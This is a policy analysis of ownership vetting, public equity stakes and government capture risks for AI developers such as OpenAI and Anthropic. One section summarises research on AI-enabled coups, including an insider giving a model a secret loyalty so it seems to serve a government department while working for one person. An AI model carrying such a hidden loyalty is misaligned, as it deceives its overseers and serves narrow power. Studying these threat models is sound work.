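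OpenAI therefore raised less than it wanted, but at a valuation 47% higher than in March. Two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off, Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Raising money had become somewhat harder, but AI developers could still sell shares to investors.

### How much of one round vetting would touch

OpenAI's March round is a useful test because its largest investments are public. Of the $122 billion total, Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Fintech News reports that individual investors supplied over $3 billion of the remaining $12 billion through their banks, so Microsoft, MGX, Temasek and all the other institutions shared at most $9 billion.

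At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI costs $42.6 billion, 10% costs $85.2 billion and 25% costs $213 billion. Amazon's $50 billion investment buys 5.9%, while Nvidia and SoftBank get 3.5% each. If the law counted only new purchases, only Amazon would exceed 5%, and no investor would reach 10%. Amazon would start below 5%, because $35 billion of its investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

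A vetting law would normally count shares that an investor already owned. Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and the new shares would have reduced that to about 23%. Microsoft would have needed to spend another $16 billion to get back to 25%, but the three big buyers left only $12 billion in shares for everyone else. SoftBank had also invested heavily in 2025. It probably already owned at least 7.6%, in which case its new shares took it past 10%. Nvidia would have needed to own 1.7% beforehand to reach 5%.

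In the table, SoftBank is assumed to have had that much and Nvidia less. The amounts are ranges because Microsoft's contribution could be anything up to $9 billion.

| Rule | Investors affected | Their new money | Left if all of them withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet holders of 5% or more | Amazon, SoftBank, Microsoft | $80–89 billion | $33–42 billion |
| Vet holders of 10% or more | SoftBank, Microsoft | $30–39 billion | $83–92 billion |
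| Vet holders of 25% or more | None | None | $122 billion |
| Exclude foreign state investors, with no vetting | MGX, Temasek and perhaps others | At most $9 billion | At least $113 billion |
| Exclude them and vet at 5% | All of the above | $80–89 billion | $33–42 billion |
| Exclude them and vet at 10% | All of the above except Amazon | $30–39 billion | $83–92 billion |
| Exclude them and vet at 25% | MGX, Temasek and perhaps others | At most $9 billion | At least $113 billion |

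Excluding foreign states would remove little capital, because they and Microsoft together invested at most $9 billion. The exclusion would miss state money invested through private fund managers, which a list of investors does not show. Banning all foreign investors would remove much more capital, because the ban would also cover SoftBank, a private Japanese company.

Vetting would probably drive away much less capital than the table's last column implies. The European studies of investment screening found losses of at most about 22% of deals. At that rate, OpenAI would lose up to $20 billion with a 5% threshold and up to $9 billion with a 10% threshold. Amazon could also have avoided vetting at the 5% threshold by investing about $8 billion less.

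However, an average rate is a poor guide to a round this concentrated. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the money, so the result would depend on two or three decisions. If a regulator rejected Amazon, or Amazon withdrew because it disliked the vetting questions, OpenAI would lose 41% of the round.

### Why most of Anthropic's investors have no control

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in separating money from votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

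| Class | Who holds it | Power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No votes unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company of the seven founders, with a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
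| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters | None |

(OpenAI's Class N stock, by contrast, carries the power to appoint directors.)

The Trust picks four of the seven directors, and the other three are decided by a general vote in which the founders have a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. One current trustee is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2008. Mowshowitz thinks the founders have more power than the Trust, because they and the employees can together overrule it.

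An official vetting Anthropic's controllers would look at seven founders and a few trustees. Their power comes from shares with no claim on profits, so vetting or even replacing them would not take away any of the $107 billion that other people paid for stock in November.

Other investors would find it hard to gain control. An investor needs about a tenth of all Class A shares to have 5% of the general vote, a fifth to have 10%, and slightly more than half to have 25%. A law modelled on the Bank Holding Company Act would apply once an investor held 25% of the Class A shares, before they had 25% of the general vote.

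Amazon and Google have no general voting rights in Anthropic. Their stakes are also below the one-third ceiling the Federal Reserve set in 2008, and Amazon's would stay below it, at 23.6%, even if Amazon converted all its notes into shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the shares become voting stock once Amazon and Google sell them. The Federal Reserve tolerated a similar arrangement in banks.

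Giving up votes does not seem to put investors off. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Technology firms with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed slightly. This does not show that unequal votes are good for investors, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on keeping control, while a struggling firm might have to offer votes to sell any shares.

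One weakness of the structure as an answer to vetting is that a supplier can have influence without votes. Anthropic warns investors that its partners' overlapping roles create conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". A regulator who counted business relationships, as the Federal Reserve does with banks, might well conclude that Amazon and Google need approval. A wider definition of control would do more to keep out bad influence, but it would put over $300 billion of existing stakes under review.

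The founders' share of the general vote disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. The Class A holders would then have the whole general vote. Someone with a tenth of the Class A shares would go from 5% of the vote to 10% without buying anything, and might need approval to keep the shares they already owned.

### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

On 5 June 2026 President Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him describing a deal in which the public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026), but did not say how large the stakes would be. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants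 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no legal mechanism for such a scheme existed.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more. His bill, published on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would go into a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026)). An independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that it thought harmful to the public (McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026)). Supporters expect the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5% would give every American roughly $1,000.

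The $7 trillion estimate only makes sense if the tax also reaches giants such as Google, which would have to supply most of the total. The specialist developers OpenAI and Anthropic were worth about $1.8 trillion together in early July, so half of both would come to $900 billion.

OpenAI's own idea is the mildest. In April it published a policy paper proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and pay the returns to households. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, valued that stake at $42.6 billion. At November's price it would be worth $62.5 billion. The talks were at an early stage, other developers might have to give 5% as well, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

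A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, PYMNTS reported. Anthropic later set aside 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, for a Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $70 billion, more than OpenAI offered the government. But the fund is Anthropic's own, and its shares carry no general voting rights.

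As far as public reports show, none of the proposals had produced a law or a signed agreement by early December 2026. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

None of them would make up for missing private capital either, because a donated or confiscated share brings the company no money. Private capital was also still available. OpenAI had closed a $122 billion round about two months before Trump spoke, and SpaceX raised its $75 billion a week afterwards.

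Sanders's tax is a clear case of the government demanding equity from firms that have other funding, while OpenAI's offer appears voluntary. Trump's version could turn out to be a demand or a voluntary arrangement. It is hard to call an offer free when the government receiving it also decides which models the company may export, and Intel's directors faced similar pressure.

The proposals could create a shortage of private capital that does not exist today, because the threat of the government taking shares would deter investors even without owner vetting. An investor who sees a 10% chance of losing half of a stake to a tax will pay about 5% less for it. A higher chance, or fear of a second tax after the first, would lower the price further.

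### What would have to go wrong

Vetting would push a developer toward state ownership only if four conditions held at once: ordinary investors stopped buying its shares, few people had approval to buy large stakes, no lender would make up the missing funding, and the government thought the firm too important to let shrink.

Suppose a developer needs to raise $70 billion to cover a year of computing bills, and would be worth $300 billion afterward. Suppose also that nobody will lend to it, and that vetting is so unpleasant that every investor who needs approval withdraws. The table shows three markets of increasing severity.

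| Market | Passive investors offer | Investors who need approval offer | Shortfall without vetting | Shortfall with vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild slump | $80 billion | $40 billion | None | None |
| Deep slump | $40 billion | $50 billion | None | $30 billion |
| Panic | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $60 billion |

Vetting makes no difference in the mild slump. In the panic, a government that wants to save the firm has to buy shares with or without vetting, and vetting raises its stake from 13% to 20%. Vetting determines whether the government becomes a shareholder only in the deep slump, where the government takes 10% of the firm with vetting and nothing without it. The big banks of October 2008 were closer to the panic, which is one reason vetting explains so little of what happened to them.

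### Why these conditions could coincide

A single shock, such as a year of disappointing AI revenue, could produce most of these conditions. Share prices would fall first, and vetting would then affect more investors, as it did at the weakest banks in 2008. An investment of $40 billion buys less than 3% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion but over 13% of one worth $300 billion. An investor whose stake was small enough to count as passive in a boom would need approval for the same investment in a slump, when the firm would be least able to wait.

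Lenders might leave at the same time. The developers borrow partly from their own suppliers, whose profits depend on the same boom. Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for chips at 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed it all at once and paid nothing for three years, it would owe about $54 billion. Google can make its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could lose that money if sales fell short. Zinner notes that Google's $10 billion purchase in November already halved what Anthropic could still request from Google.

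The suppliers are also a small group. If Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Broadcom all became cautious in the same quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose shareholders, lenders and sources of cheap chips at the same time. A bank in 2008 could at least look for investors who had no other business with it.

A government might also decide that a developer was too important to fail because of its financial commitments, regardless of how good its models were. Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon over $230 billion, and they are presumably building data centres in the expectation of that money. If Anthropic could not pay, the losses would spread to the two companies' shareholders and lenders, much as one bank's failure damages others. Each new contract slightly strengthens this case for a rescue.

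### Why they probably would not

An AI developer has much more time to raise money than a bank in a crisis. Lehman's lenders could demand their money within days, whereas Anthropic's commitments fall due over many years, and it has enough cash for the next few years even if it raises nothing. A firm with two years' warning can sell non-voting shares, find a partner or apply for approval, and it can wait out a four-month review without running out of money.

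The suppliers also have good reason to be patient. If Anthropic could not pay Amazon, Amazon could demand the $110 billion it was owed and perhaps get a fraction of it, or accept slower payment and keep both a customer and the value of its shares in Anthropic. A handful of large suppliers can negotiate such a deal in a way that a bank's thousands of scattered creditors cannot. Developers can also cut spending on new models, although one that did so alone would risk falling behind its rivals.

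Any single developer is also probably replaceable. Most of Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI or Google within months, with some trouble, so its failure would hurt them less than losing a national power grid would. The case for a rescue would be stronger if all the developers failed together, or if the armed forces depended on one company's models. Even then, the government could pay for the models it needed, or lend money, without owning shares.

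Finally, the law would have to be much stricter than most vetting is to push developers toward state ownership. If it vetted only investors with stakes of 10% or more, OpenAI could have lost every vetted investor in March and still raised over $80 billion. Some of the lost investors would return for non-voting shares, unless the law counted those too.

Anthropic has cash and non-voting shareholders, so vetting is unlikely to lead to a government rescue of the company in the next few years. OpenAI is harder to judge. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn, against commitments of more than $665 billion, and it has postponed its listing until 2027. Outsiders cannot tell how long it could manage without new investors until it publishes full accounts.

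## How a government stake in an AI company could lead to capture

A government could acquire shares in an AI developer even if the developer had enough private money, for instance by accepting the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered. The main danger is capture. A firm captures the state when officials use public power for the firm's benefit, and officials capture a firm when they use it to serve those in office. Owning shares might encourage capture in four ways: regulators could treat the firm leniently, officials could favour it over its rivals, politicians could make demands on it, and a few people in government could gain access to its most powerful models.

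### Softer regulation

A regulator whose government owns part of a firm has a reason to be lenient, because a strict decision can lower the value of the government's shares. Suppose the US government owned 5% of OpenAI, worth $62.5 billion at November's price, and a regulator delayed a new model for safety tests. If the delay cut OpenAI's value by 2%, the government's shares would lose $1.25 billion. Fines create much less of a conflict, because the government would collect all of a $100 million fine and lose only about $5 million on its shares.

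The best evidence on how regulators treat publicly owned facilities comes from American environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act between 2000 and 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act between 2010 and 2013. The comparison adjusted for factors including past violations, local incomes and differences between states.

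| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Breaking air rules seriously | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of drinking water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine after breaking air rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
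| Any sanction after breaking air rules | 1% less likely | No |
| Formal action after breaking water rules | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase adds about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, the difference in air violations was no longer statistically significant.

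The proposed explanation for this pattern is political. The manager of a public power plant must get money for new filters from elected officials, while a private firm can more easily pass the cost on to its customers. Penalties also work badly on public bodies. A fine takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and the regulator can't close a town's only water supply. Public bodies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of fights over a dam that broke environmental law, Congress gave it an exemption.

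Most of these reasons would not apply to an AI developer in which a government held a small stake. The developer would still raise money from customers and private investors, and its customers could turn to a rival if a regulator stopped one of its models. Local governments owned most of the public facilities in the study, while federal and state officials regulated them. The regulators were therefore lenient towards other governments' property and usually had no financial interest of their own.

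A federal stake would give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates, and one department could handle both the investment and the regulation. The Commerce Department negotiated the Intel stake, and it also ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence in June 2026. The officials who write such orders would not share in the profit, so pressure to be lenient would more likely come from politicians who want to boast about the government's returns. Konisky and Teodoro's results support a general worry about governments regulating what they own, but cannot show how much difference a 5% or 10% stake would make.

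### Favours over rivals

Officials who want a public stake to do well can also help the firm in ways that hurt its competitors. The most tempting favours are those that cost the Treasury nothing. If a $10 billion federal contract earns a firm $2 billion in profit, a government with a 5% stake gets $100 million of that, far less than it spent. But if an export licence adds 1% to the value of a firm worth $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake gains $625 million. Refusing a licence to the firm's main rival might have a similar effect.

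A stake could also lead lenders to expect a rescue, since officials would be embarrassed to let a partly public firm fail. If that expectation lowered the interest rate on $50 billion of debt by two percentage points, the firm would save $1 billion a year, and its rivals would not.

Most evidence for such favours concerns political connections rather than government shareholdings. Politically connected banks were more likely to get capital in 2008, before the government owned any part of them. *The Costs of Political Influence* (Desai and Olofsgård, 2011) describes economic favours for connected firms as common around the world.

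*Do Politically Connected Firms Undermine Their Own Competitiveness?* models political favours as an exchange in which politicians make business easier for a firm, and the firm keeps more workers than it needs so that voters do not blame the politicians for unemployment. The firm's fixed costs fall, but expanding becomes more expensive because the number of unneeded workers grows with the firm. An AI developer that accepted help on similar terms could become less able to compete.

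If companies can win favours through connections alone, banning public stakes would leave most of the problem in place. If a government took the same percentage of every leading developer, as Sam Altman reportedly suggested, it would have little financial reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. But it would profit from protecting the group against newcomers, including any that release their models for free.

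### Political demands on the firm

Governments have often used firms they own for political ends. *Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) collects examples. French politicians chose to build the supersonic Concorde instead of an airliner that more airlines would want. The French state bank Crédit Lyonnais lost billions on doubtful loans to friends of the Socialist Party. Italian state firms built factories in the south, where the ruling Christian Democrats had their base. American city agencies typically employed 20% to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output.

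Shleifer and Vishny built a model to explain when politicians get their way with a firm. The politician wants the firm to hire workers it does not need, because those workers will be grateful at the next election, while the firm's manager wants profit. The politician can offer a subsidy, which uses public money but may cause trouble with the finance ministry. The outcome depends on who controls hiring and who receives the profits.

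Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year, and a politician wants it to hire 1,000 workers it doesn't need at $100,000 each. The table shows who pays for them.

| Who decides on hiring | State's share of profits | Cost to the Treasury | Cost to private shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 100% | $100 million | None |
| Politician | 10% | $10 million | $90 million |
| Politician | None | None | $100 million |
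| Manager | Any | At least $100 million in subsidy | None |

Unneeded jobs cost the Treasury least when the politician controls hiring and private shareholders own the profits. If the state owned the whole firm, the Treasury would lose $100 million and have good reason to object. Shleifer and Vishny therefore conclude that a tightly regulated private firm can end up with more unneeded workers than a state-owned one. If managers control hiring, a politician has to pay for every favour, however much of the firm the state owns.

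The risk of capture may depend more on control over decisions than on the number of shares, which is a serious reply to people who fear state ownership as such. By this reasoning, the golden share in U.S. Steel is riskier than the Intel stake because it gives the government a veto without exposing it to losses.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, if politicians and managers can bribe each other freely, ownership makes no difference to how many people the firm hires, because the two sides always reach the bargain that suits them both. Shleifer and Vishny also assume that the extra jobs have no value to society, but some official demands on an AI developer, such as a request for more safety testing, could benefit the public.

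Officials could ask an AI developer for jobs or data centres in a swing state. They could also ask it to change its AI models, for example to give more favourable answers about the president or to refuse more requests from opposition campaigns. Shareholders would notice the expense of hiring 1,000 people, but changing an AI model's answers costs almost nothing until customers notice. Private shareholders' interest in profit is therefore a weaker protection here than in the theoretical model.

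### Access to powerful models

Anyone who tries to seize power today needs many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

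They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
- Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve a government department while working for that person.
- A few executives or officials could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

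*AI-enabled coups*, a summary by the research group Forethought, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. It says a coup is possible even in an established democracy.

The argument is a forecast, so no past case can prove or disprove it. It depends largely on whether a small group could get far enough ahead without colleagues, courts or rival developers noticing. The group would also need physical force, and as long as that force consists of human soldiers, some of them can refuse.

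Shares would add little to the danger of capture unless they came with other rights. The government can already buy models and restrict their export, and the Defense Production Act lets it direct private firms to serve national defence. A shareholder has no right to use a company's models. Owning 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares would give the government only about 2.5% of the general vote, and ordinary shares in OpenAI would give it no say in choosing directors.

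A board seat would give the government more influence, because directors can learn about a model before its release and help choose the chief executive. An official on the board could privately ask for early access, then support removing executives who refused. An export order, by contrast, can be challenged in court. But a single director can be outvoted, and directors owe a legal duty to the company.

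A government director might also help prevent a coup, because a developer's own leaders could attempt one. An outsider with access to the company's records has a better chance of discovering a secret loyalty than an official who sees only the finished product. But Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and a government with a large stake in one supplier would have a reason not to.

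### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two episodes in 2026 show how much influence a government can have over a company without owning any of it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the first. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

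On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

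Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do when they wrote surveillance law. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers.

The government saw the dispute as a private company trying to limit the armed forces. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche, who wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits.

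The courts have disagreed. In August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She did not believe officials feared sabotage, partly because Hegseth had considered treating the company as essential to national security and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

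In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

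Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling. It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree to rehear the case.

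The government did all this as a customer and a regulator. If it had also been a major shareholder with directors on the board, the dispute might have stayed private. Anthropic could refuse publicly and sue because the government had not chosen its directors. AIG's board, after four years with the government as its largest shareholder, decided not to sue. But a stake might also have made officials more reluctant to threaten Anthropic's business, because a government with 5% of a company worth $1.5 trillion loses $750 million whenever the shares fall by 1%.

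### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after reports about his private life. The board turned down his offer to return, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). On 22 November, Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back. The next day, the company announced that its directors had voted unanimously to do so.

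In an interview quoted in *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026), Trump took credit for Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's CEO, saying of the directors, "I convinced them." The board said that Huang was the right person for the job and that senior officials had satisfied it that he was not a security risk. *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Vice President JD Vance worked to get the board the assurances it needed that the administration did not consider Huang a threat and that he was not facing criminal charges.

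The board had a good business reason to change its mind, since Nvidia's shares rose 34% on the news. The assurances may have removed the only real obstacle. But only the government could give them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether Nvidia had misled investors. Directors in that position have reason to do what a president asks, even if he makes no threat. The public record does not show how much each of these reasons mattered.

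Trump personally owned Nvidia shares, although the federal government had no stake in the company. Gioino reports that Trump's shares were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House says that outside advisers manage his investments without direction from him, and his disclosures contain no evidence that he ordered any trades. Richard Painter, George W. Bush's chief White House ethics lawyer, still sees a risk that officials will choose policies that raise the value of such holdings. Federal conflict-of-interest rules do not formally bind the president.

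The government got what it wanted from Nvidia but not from Anthropic, partly because it asked for different things. Nvidia's directors could make their shareholders richer by agreeing, while Anthropic would have had to give up limits it considered essential to its purpose. Shares would have let the government also press either company by voting against directors who refused, but neither episode suggests that it needed shares to get either company's attention.

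### The case for public shares

Public shares would give citizens, including people whose jobs AI replaces, part of the wealth it creates. At November's prices, 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic were together worth about $137.5 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year could give every American about $16, far less than the roughly $1,000 expected from Bernie Sanders's 50% tax. A tax on profits could also raise money without giving officials shareholder votes, but a developer may become extremely valuable years before it has much profit to tax.

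Shares can also make government influence more open. Trump would not say whether he had called into Nvidia's board meeting, only that he "was represented" there. A government shareholder could publish its votes and name its director, whom Congress could question. Voters would then know what the government had asked for. The existing federal stakes are not this open, and a government with shares could still make private calls.

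Keeping companies in private hands does not prevent capture either. American electric utilities depend on state regulators for their profits, so they have a strong reason to influence who becomes a regulator. *Power Play* describes the case of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Prosecutors charged it with bribing politicians to make a friendly lobbyist head of the state's utility commission and to pass a law bailing out its nuclear plants. AI developers have a similar incentive when their profits depend on export licences and safety rules.

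Private control of a developer can also be concentrated. Seven founders hold a majority of Anthropic's general vote, and the people in charge of any developer could try to use its models for their own political ends. A public shareholder with enough votes could resist them. A public stake would be less useful against bribery of the kind alleged in Ohio, because an official who already wanted to favour a company could more easily justify doing so if taxpayers owned part of it.

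## Ways to vet owners without ending in state control

Better vetting rules can reduce the danger of state control by driving away fewer harmless investors, which makes a firm less likely to run short of money. If the firm runs short anyway and the government takes a stake, other rules can limit how much power the shares carry and how long the government keeps them.

### Clear limits for passive investors

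An investor who cannot tell whether a stake counts as control may buy less than the law allows, or nothing. In 2020 the Federal Reserve clarified its "controlling influence" test by publishing fixed limits, which Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Reserve Final Rule for Determining “Control”* (2020) sets out in full. The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor controls a bank if it goes over any limit in its column.

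| Investor's share of the votes | Under 5% | 5% to 9.99% | 10% to 14.99% | 15% to 24.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on the board | Under half | Under a quarter | Under a quarter | Under a quarter |
| Business with the bank, as a share of the bank's revenue or expenses | No limit | Under 10% | Under 5% | Under 2% |
| Investor's staff who are also bank executives | No limit | One, but not the chief executive | One, but not the chief executive | None |
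| Share of the bank's total equity | Under a third | Under a third | Under a third | Under a third |

The regulator can still find that an investor has control based on the facts of a case, but it does not generally expect to do so when the investor stays within the limits, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020). The regulator also stopped asking new investors for its standard passivity commitments.

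Fixed limits make vetting somewhat less thorough, because an investor can stay just inside every limit and still have a lot of influence. The Federal Reserve closed two of the easier ways around them. With a few exceptions, it counts warrants and convertible shares as if the investor had already turned them into as many votes as possible. In unusual cases, it can also treat a loan as equity.

It is unclear whether the rule brought banks more capital. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, predicted that community banks would find it easier to raise money, according to Manatt's *Passive-Aggressive*. But the Federal Reserve expected "no major impact on the banking industry", because the limits mostly matched its existing practice.

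The largest change was for investors with under 5% of the votes. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control* notes that they gained much more flexibility, even with non-voting stakes as high as 33%. A legislature that copied this rule for AI developers would miss some of the most influential investors. Amazon and Google would probably count as passive investors in Anthropic however much computing power they sold it, unless the regulator used its power to consider the whole relationship. A rule for AI would need to apply limits on business dealings to large investors without votes too.

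### Approval before a firm needs money

A firm that is running out of money cannot wait long while officials vet a new investor, but officials can do much of the vetting in advance. CFIUS is trying this with foreign investors. Under its proposed Known Investor Program, an investor would give the US Treasury information about itself before it has a deal in mind, so that CFIUS could review its later deals faster. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* (2026), the Treasury started with a small pilot for frequent filers. In February 2026 it asked for comments before writing formal rules.

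To qualify for the programme, an investor would need a history of CFIUS filings, a clean record of keeping its commitments and few ties to adversary countries. A new fund formed during a crisis would not benefit, because it would have no filing history. Pillsbury (2026) expects the programme to help mainly frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk, and says they would have to provide much more information than in a normal filing.

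CFIUS would still review each deal, so scrutiny would weaken mainly because it relied on old information. A fund could qualify and then take money from a backer that CFIUS would have questioned. Requiring funds to report such changes would help only if someone checked that they did.

British regulators tried a related idea with new banks in 2013. Some applicants struggled to raise all their capital without knowing whether they would get a licence. The *Government response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* describes how regulators grant a licence that restricts what the bank can do, then lift the restriction once the bank has met the remaining conditions. An AI regulator could similarly approve a fund to buy up to 15% of any developer within the next two years, leaving only the details of each deal to check.

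Deadlines also help, but only if missing them has consequences. CFIUS has deadlines, yet more than a year passed between Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel and President Biden's refusal. The clock starts only when CFIUS accepts a filing, and companies can restart it by withdrawing and refiling. A stricter law could treat silence as approval and keep the original deadline when a company refiles. Officials might then have to let in an investor they had not finished checking, or they might refuse it to be safe.

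### Limits on what the government buys

With a backstop, the government invests only if private investors don't, provided its money is less attractive than theirs. The Capital Assistance Program of 2009 worked this way, and no bank used it. A government can undermine a backstop by making its terms too generous, as the Treasury deliberately did in October 2008, or by discouraging private bidders. If the terms are too harsh, a weak firm may delay asking for help until it is much weaker.

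Non-voting shares limit a government's power at shareholders' meetings. Britain held part of its RBS stake in such shares, but in 2013 it still had a majority of the votes, with 81% of the bank and 65% of the voting shares. The US government has accepted a similar limit at Intel, where it has promised to normally vote as the board recommends.

Britain also held a special share in RBS that entitled it to an extra dividend ahead of ordinary shareholders. This share limited the dividends the bank could pay anyone else, so the government had to remove it before private investors could fully take over. A ban on government votes should therefore also cover vetoes and special dividend rights.

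### When the government has to sell

A fixed sale date stops officials from keeping shares for the influence they bring, but it can cost taxpayers money. If a $1 billion stake has lost 20% of its value when the date arrives, the government loses $200 million it might have recovered by waiting. Selling in instalments reduces this risk.

Britain put value for money first when selling its shares in Lloyds, another bank it had rescued, and refused to set a timetable. It had no fixed date for RBS either, and finished selling only in 2025. The RBS sale went much faster once it followed a routine. In 2024 the government used a trading plan, under which a broker sells shares steadily, and twice sold shares back to the bank. *Manage and execute the sale or purchase of significant corporate assets*, an account by UKGI, the agency that managed the shares, records that the stake fell from 37% to 10.99%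 between January and November. The bank's rising share price also made selling easier.

An event, such as the firm's next large sale of shares to private investors, can instead trigger the government's sale of its stake. This avoids an arbitrary date but lets officials argue about whether the event has happened.

### Legal authority and public reporting

A law that expressly allows government stakes can also limit their size, purpose and duration. Without one, officials may improvise. In September 2008, neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury had authority to own a controlling stake in AIG, according to the New Bagehot Project's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, a Yale case study. Officials put the shares in a trust instead. The Federal Reserve's general counsel later said there was "a good argument" that the Fed could have held the shares itself.

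Broad wording, like the 2008 definition of a "troubled asset", can have the same effect as no law at all. A stricter law would name the kinds of shares an agency may buy and forbid it to acquire equity in any other way.

In Britain, HM Treasury's *Financial transaction control framework* now commits the finance ministry to make large new investments through expert public institutions. It also provides for a report to the public and Parliament on the value, risk and performance of what the government owns.

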